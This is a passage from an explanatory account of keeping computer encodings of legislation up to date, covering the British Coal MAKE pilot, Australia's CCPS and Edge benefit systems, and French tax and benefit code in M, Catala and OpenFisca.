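If the form asked for a date of birth, the official would use the two birth dates instead, and the rule would no longer expire. It would still be hard to check, because a reader would have to redo the subtraction to see whether the dates match the Act. The researchers' 1990 paper, in the volume edited by van Noortwijk and colleagues, gives the wrong birth years, 1888 and 1893, which would have admitted men who were only 60 in 1948 and women who were 55. Their 1992 version has the right years.

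Both shortcuts also hide the effect of an amendment. Suppose Parliament raises women's pensionable age to 65, to match men's, and makes no exception for existing pensioners. To qualify, a woman must then have been 65 on 5 July 1948, so the 103 in the official's rule should become 108. But the rule contains neither the phrase "pensionable age" nor the number 60. An engineer who searched the knowledge base for either would miss the rule, and the program would keep paying women who no longer qualified.

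The alternative is to encode each section separately:

```
Section 39(1)
    x is entitled to a Category C pension
        if x was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948
        and x satisfies the prescribed conditions

Section 27(1)
    pensionable age is 65 for a man
    pensionable age is 60 for a woman
```

The engineer now changes 60 to 65 in the last line. The rule for section 39(1) needs no edit, because it refers to pensionable age by name. If Parliament did protect existing pensioners, that protection would be a separate provision with its own rule.

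### One rule, one piece of text

The official's rule fails because it combines two sections with some arithmetic and, in the first version, today's date. Structural correspondence forbids such combinations. In *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) required every item in the knowledge base to come from a single self-contained unit of the source text, though one unit may produce several rules.

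They allowed several rules per unit because programming languages are less flexible than legal prose. Suppose a sentence grants a benefit only to people who are either widowed or both retired and disabled. Prolog needs two rules, one for each way of qualifying. MAKE therefore used an intermediate language whose rules could match the structure of the original sentence. A compiler turned these into executable rules, and engineers were supposed to edit only the intermediate version.

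Each rule also has to keep its meaning regardless of the rules around it. Some expert systems have a built-in strategy to choose between rules that apply at the same time, so adding one rule can change the effect of another. In such a system, an engineer can't confidently take a rule out, compare it with the section it encodes and put it back.

Exceptions make the requirement harder to meet. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, discuss section 79 of the Housing Act 1985, which defines a secure tenancy. Subsection (1) sets two conditions, one for the landlord and one for the tenant. Subsection (2) makes this subject to exceptions elsewhere in the Act, one of which excludes long tenancies. A programmer can write "and it is not a long tenancy" into the rule for subsection (1), then do the same for every other exception. The program will give correct answers, but its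 central rule will be long and will draw on provisions scattered across the Act. Kowalski's treatment of section 40 of the British Nationality Act has the same drawback. Routen and Bench-Capon preferred to keep subsection (2) as a statement about another rule, although the result no longer runs as a simple logic program.

For the British Coal pilot, the team worked from the Mines and Quarries Act 1954, a set of 1988 safety regulations, the company's manual for claims inspectors and several important judgments. Section 86 of the Act requires mine operators to keep all surface buildings in safe condition. Section 87(1) requires safe access to every place where someone works. Section 87(2) requires a fence or other protection wherever a worker could fall more than 10 feet, unless the foothold and, where necessary, the handhold are secure.

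The engineer first loads these provisions into the system as separate blocks of text. Next, the engineer copies phrases into notes that list what the law tests, such as whether a building is in safe condition, and links each note to its passage. From the notes comes a vocabulary, in which a high work place is a kind of work place and a work place is a kind of building. Then the engineer writes a rule for each provision. Simplified a little, the published rule for section 86 reads:

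```
Rule: Section 86
    the manager complies with the Act
        if and only if
            the building is in safe condition
            and (the building is not a work place
                 or it complies with the work place rules)
        when the manager is responsible for the building
```

The condition about work places comes from section 87, so even this demonstration contains a rule based on two sections. The system had to determine whether the manager complied with the Act, which depends on both sections. If Parliament repealed section 87, an engineer would have to edit the rule labelled section 86.

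Three developers built the pilot in six person-months, including time spent learning the tools, and two of them had never built a legal system. Bench-Capon and Coenen took this as a sign that the method could be taught and did not depend on a gifted programmer. This is evidence about building a system, though, and they acknowledged that one case could not prove the maintenance benefits they expected.

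### The tools

Suppose Parliament amends section 87(2) to cover drops of more than 6 feet instead of 10. The engineer replaces the section's stored text. The jeopardy tool then follows the links from the changed passage, through the notes and the vocabulary, to every rule that depends on it, and marks each one with a warning triangle. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a recent product, also link rules to passages of a source document.

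MAKE treated a modification, such as changing the number in the rule for section 87(2), as a removal followed by an addition, and ran checks after each step. Removing a rule can leave other rules without a purpose, or leave a conclusion that nothing can establish. Adding one can duplicate an existing rule or contradict it. Since most maintenance sessions involve several edits, Bench-Capon and Coenen recommended running all the checks again at the end.

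The engineer can follow these dependencies on the rule map, a diagram of the whole rule base that runs from the facts a user has to supply to the question the system answers. Clicking on a rule displays the material it came from. The map would show that the rule labelled section 86 depends on the work place rules. The jeopardy tool can also list the rules that an edited rule uses or that use it.

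Changing the vocabulary can also make a rule wrong even though nobody has edited it. Suppose the system records each claimant as either an employee or a contractor, and one rule checks for "contractor" when it means "not an employee". If an engineer adds "trainee" as a third option, that rule gives wrong answers for trainees. The jeopardy tool was meant to find such rules too.

The check for soft inconsistency is the most unusual of the consistency checks, because it needs knowledge that the rules don't contain. The MAKE tool looked for groups of facts that would produce a contradiction if a user entered them together, and a person then judged whether they could really occur together. *Two Aspects of the Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and colleagues, 1993) describes this version of the tool.

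The checks so far are mostly verification. For validation, MAKE relied on rule animation and on an expert who compared each rule with its source by eye. In animation, the engineer clicks to enter facts about an imaginary work place with an 8-foot drop, no fence and no secure foothold, and watches which conclusions follow. The manager complies with section 87(2) under the old rule but not under the new one. If the result is surprising, a "why not" tool tests each condition of a chosen rule and reports which ones are false. A provenance tool then follows the links from the faulty rule back to its source text.

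Few of these tools were complete in 1992:

| Tool or check | State of development |
|---|---|
| Rule map | Working for some time, with changes still under way |
| Redundant and missing rules | Algorithms existed but missed some cases |
| Contradiction and soft inconsistency | Under development, and able to find only some of the defects |
| Jeopardy tool | Warning triangles partly automatic, other work in progress |
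| Vocabulary browser | Working, with some functions missing |
| Rule animation | Part of the environment by 1993 |

Bench-Capon and Coenen thought that finding every inconsistency might be computationally impractical, but that finding some was better than finding none. In *Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992), they report that the prototypes ran on the pilot and were "well received", but they do not say by whom.

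Even if the jeopardy tool were finished, it could only start from a change that somebody had already noticed and entered. It also depends on links to existing text. Roughly half of the changes in British Coal's list were judgments or shifts in outside opinion and practice, which usually don't replace a passage already in the system. If a court decides what counts as a "secure foothold", for example, the text of section 87(2) doesn't change, so an engineer has to learn of the judgment, load it and link it to the right rule by hand. The tool therefore helps most with amendments, which are also the easiest changes to notice.

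### What became of MAKE

ICL (1992) reported in its technical journal that in May 1992 the project was nearly over and the pilot for British Coal's Insurance and Pensions Division was still under development. A book on maintaining knowledge-based systems followed in 1993. Coenen last updated his web page about the project, the University of Liverpool's *MAKE*, in June 1999. It lists the development environment and publications up to 1994 but mentions no system in live use.

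The pilot therefore probably never reached the claims staff. The government privatised the coal industry in 1994, which may have ended interest in finishing it. The published papers describe how the team built an encoding with good links to its sources, but not what happened to it over a year of judgments, regulations and policy decisions. MAKE identified the maintenance problem clearly and offered a sensible method, but its central claim, that a small change in the law would need only a small change in the encoding, was not tested at the scale of British Coal's own list.

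### Expertise and untidy law

Paul Bratley and colleagues at the University of Montreal objected in 1991 that structural correspondence would be lost in a useful system. As Bench-Capon and Coenen summarise the objection, a useful system must add to the encoded statute expertise about how to interpret the law and apply its vague terms, and these additions destroy the match between rules and text.

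Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that in the offices they had in mind, the expertise was also written down, as guidance for the clerks. An engineer could encode the guidance the same way as the statute, with one rule for each piece, and keep the two sets of rules apart. This is a reasonable answer for British Coal, which had a manual for its claims inspectors. It works less well for knowledge that isn't in a manual. A clerk may know that a certain firm of solicitors has become quicker to sue long before anyone writes it down.

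Basing rules on guidance also delays updates. Many British benefits officials thought in terms of the department's manuals rather than the legislation, so Bench-Capon and Coenen recommended encoding the manual for such users. They accepted that engineers would have to wait for a revised manual before updating the system. If the new law is already in force, both the manual and the encoding are wrong in the meantime.

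Two years later, the Montreal group described a related problem in *Legal interpretation in expert systems* (Poulin, Bratley and colleagues, 1993). Most rule-based systems hold only one interpretation of each provision, while lawyers know that a provision can often have more than one. A link from a rule to section 87(2) records where the rule came from, but doesn't show that another reader might have understood "secure foothold" differently.

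Marek Sergot, one of the nationality program's creators, raised a different objection. Years of amendments can leave a statute so disorganised that its layout no longer reflects the subject it regulates, and an encoding that copies the layout will be just as disorganised. Bench-Capon and Coenen called this a serious objection but did not change their position. They argued that Parliament will go on amending the untidy text, so an engineer who has reorganised it must work out afresh where each amendment belongs. The experts who check the rules also know the untidy version. This argument seems right for a system that has to last, although they conceded that a small or short-lived system might not justify the effort.

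### Three faithful encodings of one law

Nearly two decades later, Bench-Capon returned to the subject with Thomas Gordon, a researcher in Berlin. In *Isomorphism and Argumentation* (2009), they examined five provisions of German law on family support. The first obliges relatives in direct line, such as parents and children, to support each other. The other four release a relative from this duty when the person asking is not needy, when the relative can't afford it, when the person asking became needy through their own immoral behaviour, or when support would cause the relative undue hardship.

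They encoded these provisions in four ways. The first put everything into a single rule, which broke structural correspondence. The other three each had one rule per provision and satisfied the 1992 definition, but they behaved differently.

Max's relative Gertrude is needy, but Max can't afford to support her. In one faithful encoding, the general provision gives a reason to conclude that Max must pay, and the provision on means gives a reason to conclude that he need not. The program presents a conflict, which a standard of proof has to settle. In another, the provision on means makes the general rule inapplicable to Max, so there is no conflict. The third mixes these approaches: lack of need or means makes the general rule inapplicable, while immoral behaviour and undue hardship count as arguments against it.

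The differences affect who has to prove what, how the program explains its answer, and how an office would run the scheme. The first faithful version fits an office that sends every relative a demand together with four grounds of appeal. Under the second, clerks would have to look into immorality and hardship at the outset. The mixed version suits an office that routinely checks finances and leaves the more delicate questions to senior staff or a court. The legal experts on the authors' project tended to prefer the second version, but the statute does not specify which is right.

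This limits how much structural correspondence can help with maintenance. Suppose the legislature adds an exception for relatives who are still students. Every faithful version needs one new rule, and an engineer can see where it goes. But the engineer still has to decide whether students fall outside the duty automatically or must argue for the exemption, and the new provision may not settle that. Bench-Capon and Gordon concluded that someone who knows how the law works in practice has to guide the encoding.

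## Australian veterans' and family benefit systems

Officials at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs used an expert system for years, whereas British Coal's claims staff probably never used the MAKE pilot. The department pays pensions to veterans disabled by their service and to the families of those who died from it. In late 1992 SoftLaw, a young Canberra company, began building the department's Compensation Claims Processing System (CCPS). The rules ran on STATUTE, SoftLaw's expert system shell, which later became Oracle Policy Automation. The department introduced CCPS in every state between March and September 1994, and staff were still using it when auditors visited in 2000.

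Until then, a claim passed through at least nine stages, with a different officer responsible for each. The department aimed to decide claims within 180 days but usually failed, and claimants who appealed commonly waited up to three years. The result also depended on which office handled the claim, with acceptance rates for disability claims ranging from 55% to 68% across the six offices.

The work suited rules because it was repetitive. In *CCPS*, SoftLaw's own account of the project, Burgess, Cremen and colleagues (1994) describe a survey of 500 claims. Seventeen medical conditions accounted for 60% of them, and almost 90% were based on a smoking habit that the veteran had picked up in the forces.

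### Writing the policy before the rules

The department had no detailed policy for SoftLaw to encode, so it had to write one. It produced Statements of Principle for 130 common conditions, each listing the ways in which service could have caused the condition. The Statement for hepatitis B, for example, covers a veteran who received an organ transplant, without adequate screening for the virus, as treatment for something that service had caused. Simplified a little, the rules for that item read:

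```
Contention 3: organ transplant
    accept the hepatitis B on this basis if
        the veteran has had an organ transplant          (ask)
        and the transplant came before the hepatitis B   (ask)
        and it treated a known illness or injury         (ask)
        and that illness or injury gives the link
            to service                                   (see 3.1)
    otherwise do not accept it on this basis

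Contention 3.1: link to service
    the link exists if
        screening of the organ was inadequate            (ask)
        and service caused the illness or injury         (ask)
    otherwise there is no link
```

An official could compare these rules with the Statement line by line, which is the benefit Bench-Capon and Coenen expected from structural correspondence. The "otherwise" lines spell out what Prolog's negation as failure leaves implicit. The encoders also added a condition that the transplant must have come first, which the Statement's item does not mention. The officer still decides the hardest question, whether service caused the original illness.

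Deciding whether an illness was related to service could mean investigating a chain of other illnesses. For example, service-related cirrhosis of the liver can cause gallstones, which can cause pancreatitis. By law the department had to consider every possible link to service, whether or not the veteran raised it, so an officer could not reject a pancreatitis claim without ruling out gallstones and cirrhosis. CCPS mapped these chains and blocked a rejection until the officer had dealt with all of them. It allowed an acceptance as soon as one link to service was established.

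The department had first issued the Statements on paper and told staff to follow them. According to Burgess and colleagues, the differences between offices then grew. If so, a clearer policy was not enough without a program to apply it, but the company selling the program had an interest in saying this.

### The department's estimates and the auditors' figures

The Australian National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, examined the veterans' scheme several times. Its *Review of Veterans' Appeals Against Disability Compensation Entitlement Decisions* (2001) gives its own findings separately from the department's estimates:

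| | Department's estimate | Audit Office's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Time | From 160 days to about 60, including appeals | From 157 days in 1991–92 to 102 in 1995–96, and later about 73, for first decisions |
| Cost | A$2–3 million a year saved in running costs, or at least A$6 million with overheads | Average first decision down from A$993 in 1991–92 to about A$530 in 1999–2000 |
| Consistency | More consistent decisions | Some acceptance rates converged between states, but differences remained |

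The auditors relied on the department's records and warned that the older cost figures were only estimates. They reported that CCPS arrived about a year late and cost more than A$7 million to develop, roughly double the earlier estimates. Even so, the department was deciding more claims at a lower total cost.

The improvements can't all be attributed to CCPS, because the department reorganised the work at the same time. One officer now handled a claim from start to finish, and the department reviewed far more of its own decisions before they reached an outside board. Appeals to that board fell by almost 20% as a share of decisions between 1993–94 and the 2001 audit. These results are encouraging, but none of the figures measures how often the rules gave the right answer.

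### Keeping up with the Statements

The first Statements were departmental policy. In 1994 the government created the Repatriation Medical Authority, an independent panel of five medical experts, to write them instead. Its Statements go before both Houses of Parliament and bind everyone who decides a claim, from the claims officer to the appeals tribunal. By 2001 there were more than 260, and the Authority revised them as it reviewed the medical evidence.

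The Statements are unusually convenient to encode because each deals with one condition and has undisputed authority. When the Statement on gallstones is revised, an encoder can go straight to the rules for gallstones. The revision can still affect other rules, as changes to the definition of "parent" did in the nationality program. For example, a new accepted cause of gallstones also creates a new route to a pension for pancreatitis.

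There is little published evidence on how the rules were maintained. It doesn't establish who edited them when the Authority revised a Statement, how the editors tested the changes, or how long officers worked with an outdated version. In 2018, the Australian National Audit Office found that the department met its time targets for most claims but took far too long over a minority. The auditors blamed the delays on inefficient handling and criticised the department's business systems.

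SoftLaw later renamed itself RuleBurst, and in 2008 Oracle bought the technology and sold it as Oracle Policy Automation. *Archival material for "Programming Languages and the Law" 2022 Keynote* (Fifield, Dayal and Syme, 2022) lists the developers' papers, including one from 2007 on reasoning about time. Oracle's purchase suggests there was a market for such software, but it is not evidence that customers kept their rules correct.

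### Edge, the family payments system

In 1999 SoftLaw won a much larger job, an expert system for family payments. The Department of Family and Community Services set the policy for these payments, and an agency called Centrelink paid them. The scheme had an estimated 8,000 rules, and its main benefit went to about 1.8 million people. Work on the system, later named Edge, began in March 2000. It had reached only 28 of about 320 Centrelink offices when the department and Centrelink cancelled it in November 2003. The Australian National Audit Office, in *The Edge Project* (2005), put the total cost at about A$64.4 million.

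Edge showed a commentary beside each question, giving the reason for the question and identifying the relevant legislation. The policy department was responsible for ensuring that the rules matched the law and the government's intentions. SoftLaw supplied the software and expertise under contract, so an amendment to the law could add to what the company had to deliver. A government project manager gave final approval to such additions. Before each release, Centrelink staff tried the system in a test centre in Adelaide or in working offices.

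The rules seem to have been sound. Evaluators of a pilot in late 2001 found no errors of law or policy, but the pilot covered only 84 claims, all from families in simple circumstances.

Because the Edge team worked strictly from the legislation, its rules also served as a check on ISIS, Centrelink's existing mainframe system. The policy department listed 17 points on which ISIS might be departing from the law. One was that ISIS converted monthly rents as if a year had 364 days. Centrelink replied that it had fixed four of these and that the other 13 were not an issue, in some cases because ISIS followed requirements the policy department had approved. A second encoding made directly from the Act can reveal where such requirements depart from the law.

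### Why the agencies cancelled Edge

The law on family payments changed often, though less often than British Coal's list might suggest. The auditors counted some 70 amendments and ministerial determinations during the project. Of these, 29 took effect on 1 July 2000, when the main provisions of the new family payment Acts came into force, and the rest averaged about one a month. Some of the 70, such as record-keeping rules for child care services, probably did not affect families' claims. The count leaves out one of the biggest changes, a 2002 package called More Choice for Families, because it needed no legislation. The package let overpaid families choose a lower rate for the rest of the year, and it required continual rule adjustments that Edge's designers had not planned for.

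These changes were especially expensive because Centrelink's programmers had to make each one in both ISIS and Edge. Centrelink could not switch off the family payments part of ISIS until Edge could handle every kind of case. A 2003 review led by an independent consultant called this double workload unsustainable.

Most of the delay came from connecting the two systems. The team finished the original rules in April 2001, but the connected version did not start reaching offices until July 2002. Edge recorded yes-or-no answers about subsections of an Act, while ISIS expected three-character codes and details the legislation did not explicitly mention, such as a bank account. Somebody had to match each item in one system to items in the other.

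In a small survey in February 2003, most staff said that a basic claim took 5 to 10 minutes in ISIS and more than 20 in Edge. Centrelink had a target of paying 85% of these claims within 21 days, so slower processing reflected badly on its officers. The policy department told the auditors that it would have relaxed the target in return for better accuracy, but the auditors found no evidence that it had told Centrelink this.

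Edge also couldn't process many claims. In its first four weeks in live use, staff completed 38% of claims without turning to ISIS. By February 2003, a report to managers put its coverage at about 93%. Two offices then had to try Edge first for every claim, and they completed 48.5% of claims without ISIS.

The designers assumed that officers would interview families in person, with each answer determining the next question. But most families applied by post or telephone, so the team rearranged the questions to follow the paper form, which gave up much of the advantage of an expert system.

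Better accuracy might have justified the extra time. In 2001, Centrelink found errors in 70% of 617 claims processed through ISIS and concluded that Edge could have prevented 74% of those errors. The auditors thought this comparison might have favoured Edge because it assumed a finished system, which never existed. Centrelink then worked to reduce its error rates, and when it repeated the comparison in March 2003, it found no significant difference. Payments also depended on families' estimates of their income. Centrelink corrected these at the end of the year, and an expert system could do little to improve them.

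The two agencies never agreed on how to share the costs and savings, and their joint steering committee did not meet in the project's last two years. The Australian National Audit Office attributed the failure partly to the difficulty of fitting Edge into Centrelink's existing systems, not to any inherent defect in expert systems. The evidence supports this finding. Rule changes made it costly to run two systems side by side, but officers avoided Edge because it was slow and often couldn't finish a claim. Nothing in the published test results suggests that outdated rules were to blame.

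Edge gives reason to doubt that readable rules remove the need for specialists. The agencies spent A$650,000 on a version meant to let policy staff model proposed amendments themselves. Early in the work, it became clear that the rules as a whole were too complex for those staff to manipulate directly, even if each rule was plain.

### What the research prototypes lacked

Unlike the nationality program and the British Coal pilot, the veterans' system had a department that paid for it to clear a backlog, permanent staff who relied on it every day, and the Statements as an authoritative text. But Edge also had a large budget, permanent staff, and Acts of Parliament as its text, so these advantages are not enough to explain why only one of SoftLaw's systems lasted.

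The narrowness of the task probably mattered more. The CCPS rules mostly addressed whether service had caused a condition, and the program left pension payments to the department's older mainframe systems. CCPS also replaced a slow paper process, whereas Edge had to compete with a computer system that staff already knew and trusted. A single department ran the veterans' scheme, so it could write its policy in a form that suited the rules and reorganise its offices around them, while Edge's policy and offices were under separate control.

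### Official advice on encoded rules

In June 2003 Centrelink's chief executive praised Edge at the launch of a paper by the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law. The agencies cancelled the project five months later. The Council's final report, in 2004, set out 27 principles for using automated systems to help make official decisions. It advised agencies not to automate the exercise of discretion, and to have their systems generate an audit trail for each decision.

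A working group from several agencies turned the principles into a practical guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision-Making* (2007). Its checklist places "verification with stakeholders" under accuracy and has separate headings for transparent rules, audit and maintenance. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, has since updated the guide. Under the 2019 edition, *Automated Decision-making*, agencies remain responsible for managing the risks even when an outside company builds the system. A company like SoftLaw may therefore write the rules, but an agency official should approve them.

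The current edition of the guide is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025). The Australian Government Architecture, a government collection of digital policies and standards, lists quality assurance "to maintain continued accuracy" among the guide's main principles. Checking the rules only at launch would not satisfy that principle.

Some Australian laws let an official replace a computer's decision with a new one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies proposing such laws to consider whether the new decision would be open to appeal, and refers them to the Ombudsman's guide.

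Appeals are also a good reason to keep old versions of the rules, as well as a log of which version was active. A veteran's appeal could reach a tribunal years after the original claim, and by then the Medical Authority might have revised the Statement and an engineer might have changed the encoding to match.

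## French tax and benefit rules, rewritten every year

The French parliament passes a finance law every year, and these laws regularly change how the state calculates income tax. The tax authority, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), then updates its income tax program, whose design dates from 1990 and whose results are legally binding. The program had lasted thirty years by 2020, which bears on Bench-Capon and Coenen's worry that nobody could say how long an investment in encoded regulations would last.

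The DGFiP wrote the rules in M, a programming language it designed for the purpose. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) found in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* that M was outdated, that the program was getting harder to maintain, and that the DGFiP relied on workarounds to add the latest changes in the law.

### Thirty years of M

An M program mostly assigns values to variables and checks for errors. For example, one variable is 1 if the taxpayer ticks "single" and another is 1 if they tick "married". M cannot declare that a person has only one marital status, so a separate rule adds the two variables and reports an error if the total is more than 1. The 2018 rules took up 92,000 lines across 48 files.

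In the 1990s the DGFiP wanted to run the calculation twice with slightly different figures, so that taxpayers could see the effect of a reform. M could not express this, and the authority lacked the expertise to extend the language. From 1995 its programmers wrote the extra logic in C, a general-purpose language, and as they added special cases the C code grew to 35,000 lines. After many requests from the public, the authority released most of the M rules. It withheld the C code for fear that someone would exploit security flaws in it, so nobody outside the authority could fully reproduce a tax bill.

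Merigoux and colleagues built Mlang, a new compiler that translates M programs into a form a computer can run. They also designed a small companion language to replace the C code. First they had to work out exactly what M programs did, which took more than a year. They began by entering invented households into the authority's online tax simulator and comparing the results with their own. Later the DGFiP let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, on condition that they took nothing away.

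Blank boxes on the tax form were one source of trouble. A simplified rule that favours larger families shows the problem. Paraphrased from M, it reads:

```
if children + 0 is more than 2
    the tax break is 20% of the tax owed,
        but never less than the minimum break
otherwise
    the tax break is the minimum break
```

In M, a blank box has the special value "undefined", and the "+ 0" turns that into an ordinary 0. Without it, a household that left the box blank would get an undefined tax break instead of the minimum one. M treats an undefined value as zero in a subtraction, so the household would pay too much and the program would report no error. Because the "+ 0" looks pointless, a new programmer could easily remove it while tidying up. M's rounding is also unusual. It adds 0.50005 before rounding down, so 10.49996 becomes 11.

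The DGFiP's lawyers write test cases by hand every year. The researchers extracted 476 usable ones, and Mlang gave the expected result on all of them. Many of the authority's other tests were out of date because they were written for earlier editions of the tax code and involved situations that the current rules reject. The researchers also generated new tests automatically, which covered parts of the rules that the lawyers' cases did not. Passing all 476 tests is good evidence that Mlang reproduces the old system, but Mlang would also reproduce any mistake in the rules that the lawyers' tests had missed.

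By the time the paper came out, the DGFiP had formally approved a move to Mlang, and the researchers expected every French tax return to go through it within a few years. The published record does not show whether the DGFiP completed the move.

### Code beside the article of law

Mlang modernised the machinery but left the rules in the M language. Merigoux and other researchers then designed Catala, a language for writing such rules from the start (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021). Catala is for areas of law that amount to a calculation, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions, where officials rarely need to use judgment. It therefore avoids most of the open texture that caused problems in earlier systems.

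A Catala file contains the text of the law. The programmer copies in one paragraph at a time and writes the code for it directly underneath. This is a very strict form of structural correspondence. MAKE's engineers linked rules to stored passages, whereas an engineer who replaces an amended paragraph in a Catala file finds the affected code right below it.

The worked example in the paper is section 121 of the US tax code, about people who sell their main home. Sellers who owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years pay no tax on the gain, up to $250,000. The limit is $500,000 for certain married couples who file a joint tax return. Slightly simplified, the code for the two limits looks like this:

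```
(b)(1) The amount of gain excluded ... shall not exceed $250,000.

    definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A) $500,000 limitation for certain joint returns

    exception definition gain_cap
        under condition paragraph_A_applies
        consequence equals $500,000
```

Another rule defines `paragraph_A_applies`. The couple must file jointly, at least one of them must meet the ownership requirement, both must have lived in the home for long enough, and neither may have used the exclusion on another sale in the previous two years. A qualifying couple with a $400,000 gain owes no tax on it, while a single seller with the same gain owes tax on $150,000.

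The word "exception" relies on default logic, a formal system for rules that hold unless something defeats them. In its basic form, a default has a precondition *a*, a set of assumptions *b* and a conclusion *c*. If *a* is true and nothing known contradicts *b*, then *c* follows. Catala uses a stricter version. To find the limit for a sale, the program checks all the exceptions to the general rule:

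- If exactly one applies, the program uses its value.
- If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that the rule's own condition holds.
- If two or more apply and neither has priority over the other, it stops with an error.

Prolog's negation as failure can also handle exceptions, but the programmer has to mention each one in the general rule or add a condition that covers them all. In Catala, the programmer writes each exception separately and marks which rule it overrides, so the general rule can stay as short as the paragraph it encodes. Routen and Bench-Capon wanted this kind of separation for the Housing Act in 1991, but their version did not run as a simple logic program. Catala programs do run, and the researchers used a proof assistant to prove that the central steps in compiling them into other programming languages preserve their meaning. People still have to check the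 translation from law into Catala.

### Amending the exception

If Congress raises the couples' limit to $600,000, the engineer pastes in the new paragraph and changes one number beneath it. The general rule and the definition of `paragraph_A_applies` stay the same.

In practice, the old limit would still govern earlier sales. If the increase applies to sales from 1 January 2027, the engineer needs both versions:

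```
    exception definition gain_cap
        under condition paragraph_A_applies
            and date_of_sale is before 1 January 2027
        consequence equals $500,000

    exception definition gain_cap
        under condition paragraph_A_applies
            and date_of_sale is on or after 1 January 2027
        consequence equals $600,000
```

If an engineer forgot to add an end date to the old exception, both exceptions would apply to a couple who sell in March 2027. The program would stop with an error, so somebody would soon notice. But if the engineer ends the old exception and forgets to write the new one, neither applies, and Catala doesn't report the gap. The program uses the general limit of $250,000, and a couple with a gain of $550,000 pay tax on $300,000 of it when they should pay none.

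### Housing benefit in 285 pages

French housing benefit is a much harder test than two paragraphs of US tax law. It costs about €18 billion a year and goes to more than 5.5 million recipients, under rules that have accumulated since 1945. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (*Règles, calcul et politique*, 2022) wanted to compare the official program with the law. The national family benefits fund (CNAF) ran two programs. It had published the code of the older one, from about 1997, but the researchers found it unreadable. It had not published the newer one, from about 2018, which used Oracle Intelligent Advisor, a later name for the product that grew out of SoftLaw's STATUTE. So they decided to write their own version in Catala.

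| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Laws and regulations collected | 106 pages |
| Catala code | 7,000 lines |
| Law and code printed together | 285 pages |
| A lawyer and a programmer working as a pair | 50 hours |
| Legal research and other programming | 120 hours |
| Total effort | 1.5 to 2 person-months |

In pair programming, two people write code together. Here the lawyer explains what a paragraph means while the programmer encodes it, and each questions the other about cases the text leaves unclear. In the section 121 example, such a pair would have to settle whether "2 years" means 730 days and whether the periods of owning and living in the home must overlap.

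The researchers found errors in the law itself. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another omitted a table of figures. The government corrected both in an order of 29 July 2022, after the researchers reported them. The earlier Catala project had found a bug in the official implementation of family benefits. Since either the law or the code can be wrong, an engineer who finds a mismatch shouldn't assume that the error is in the code.

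The team also interviewed ten officials from the ministries that oversee the CNAF. State engineers, not lawyers, wrote the housing benefit regulations. If the CNAF said that its computers could not implement a rule, the ministry rewrote the rule. This keeps the law and the program in agreement, but it gives the program's maintainers a say in what the law is. The ministries could not easily object because they had neither access to the source code nor the expertise to inspect it. The CNAF also chose the targets that the ministries set for improving its systems.

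The CNAF paid benefits from its own systems, and the Catala program was an independent replica. Catala has since reached version 1.0.0, available from the package library of OCaml, the language its compiler is written in. In February 2026 the project won a national prize for combining computer science, law and sociology, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). The prize is not evidence that any French agency uses Catala to issue tax bills or pay benefits.

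### Rules with start dates

Many amendments change only a number. OpenFisca, free software that a different part of the French government used to model taxes and benefits, takes advantage of this by storing numbers separately from formulas. Each number has a start date and a reference to the law that set it. The example in OpenFisca's documentation is an imaginary flat tax on salaries:

```
rate:
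    from 2015-01-01:  0.20
    from 2016-01-01:  0.25
    from 2017-01-01:  0.30
```

The formula multiplies the salary by the rate for the relevant date. Suppose an employee complains in February 2017 about the tax on a salary of €2,000 for December 2016. The tax is €500 at the 2016 rate and €600 at the 2017 rate. The salary was for December, so €500 is correct. A program that stored only the current rate would return €600, making it look as if the employee had paid too little.

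OpenFisca's *Legislation parameters* lists the full rate of the deductible part of the CSG, a French levy on income, as 3.8% from 1998 to 2004 and 4.2% from 2005. At the full rate, the deduction on €10,000 of income was €380 in 2004 and €420 in 2005.

Tests can have dates too. One of OpenFisca's sample tests gives a salary, the month of January 2017 and the expected tax. When an engineer adds a rate for 2018, the 2017 test remains correct, and the engineer adds a test for the new rate. Dated tests largely solve the problem of the shop whose tests still expected the old refund threshold, as long as amendments apply only to the future.

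The shop's guardrail could store its refund threshold the same way, but someone would still have to decide from the policy whether the request date or the payment date determines which threshold applies.

### One finance law, many dates

France's finance law for 2026, which Parliament passed late, shows how complicated the choice of dates can be. The law firm Simon Associés (2026) reported that the law appeared in the official journal on 20 February 2026, and that a special law had let the state collect existing taxes in the meantime.

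Unless a provision sets its own start date, the adopted text published by the Assemblée nationale applies to income tax due for 2026 and later years, and to corporation tax for financial years that end after the law's publication. An earlier version of the bill, also from the Assemblée nationale, applied to income tax due for 2025 and later years. An engineer who encoded the rules from that version would have applied some changes a year too early.

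Individual provisions also have their own dates. The tax authority's list of changes on impots.gouv.fr includes a tax credit on spending from 21 February 2026 for farmers who share machinery. A reduction for buying a home in a historic fort at Briançon covers purchases from 2029 to 2032. Depending on the provision, the relevant date for a household might be the year of the income, the day of a purchase or the day of a payment, and the encoding must use the right one.

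The list also gives the machinery credit an end date of "32.12.2028", a day that doesn't exist. OpenFisca once accepted "2015-13-32" as a start date, according to a changelog on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages, which records the fix. A program can easily detect an impossible date, but it would miss a plausible wrong one, such as 2027 instead of 2028.

The smallest period in OpenFisca's *Periods and instants* is a month, which starts on its first day. If a formula for February 2026 looks up the rules as of 1 February, it will miss the machinery credit, even for a farmer who paid on 25 February. The engineer therefore has to give the formula the exact payment date.

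### Why one date is not enough

A start date identifies when a rule applies. For a retroactive amendment, a reviewer also needs to know when the rule became part of the law and when someone added it to the program.

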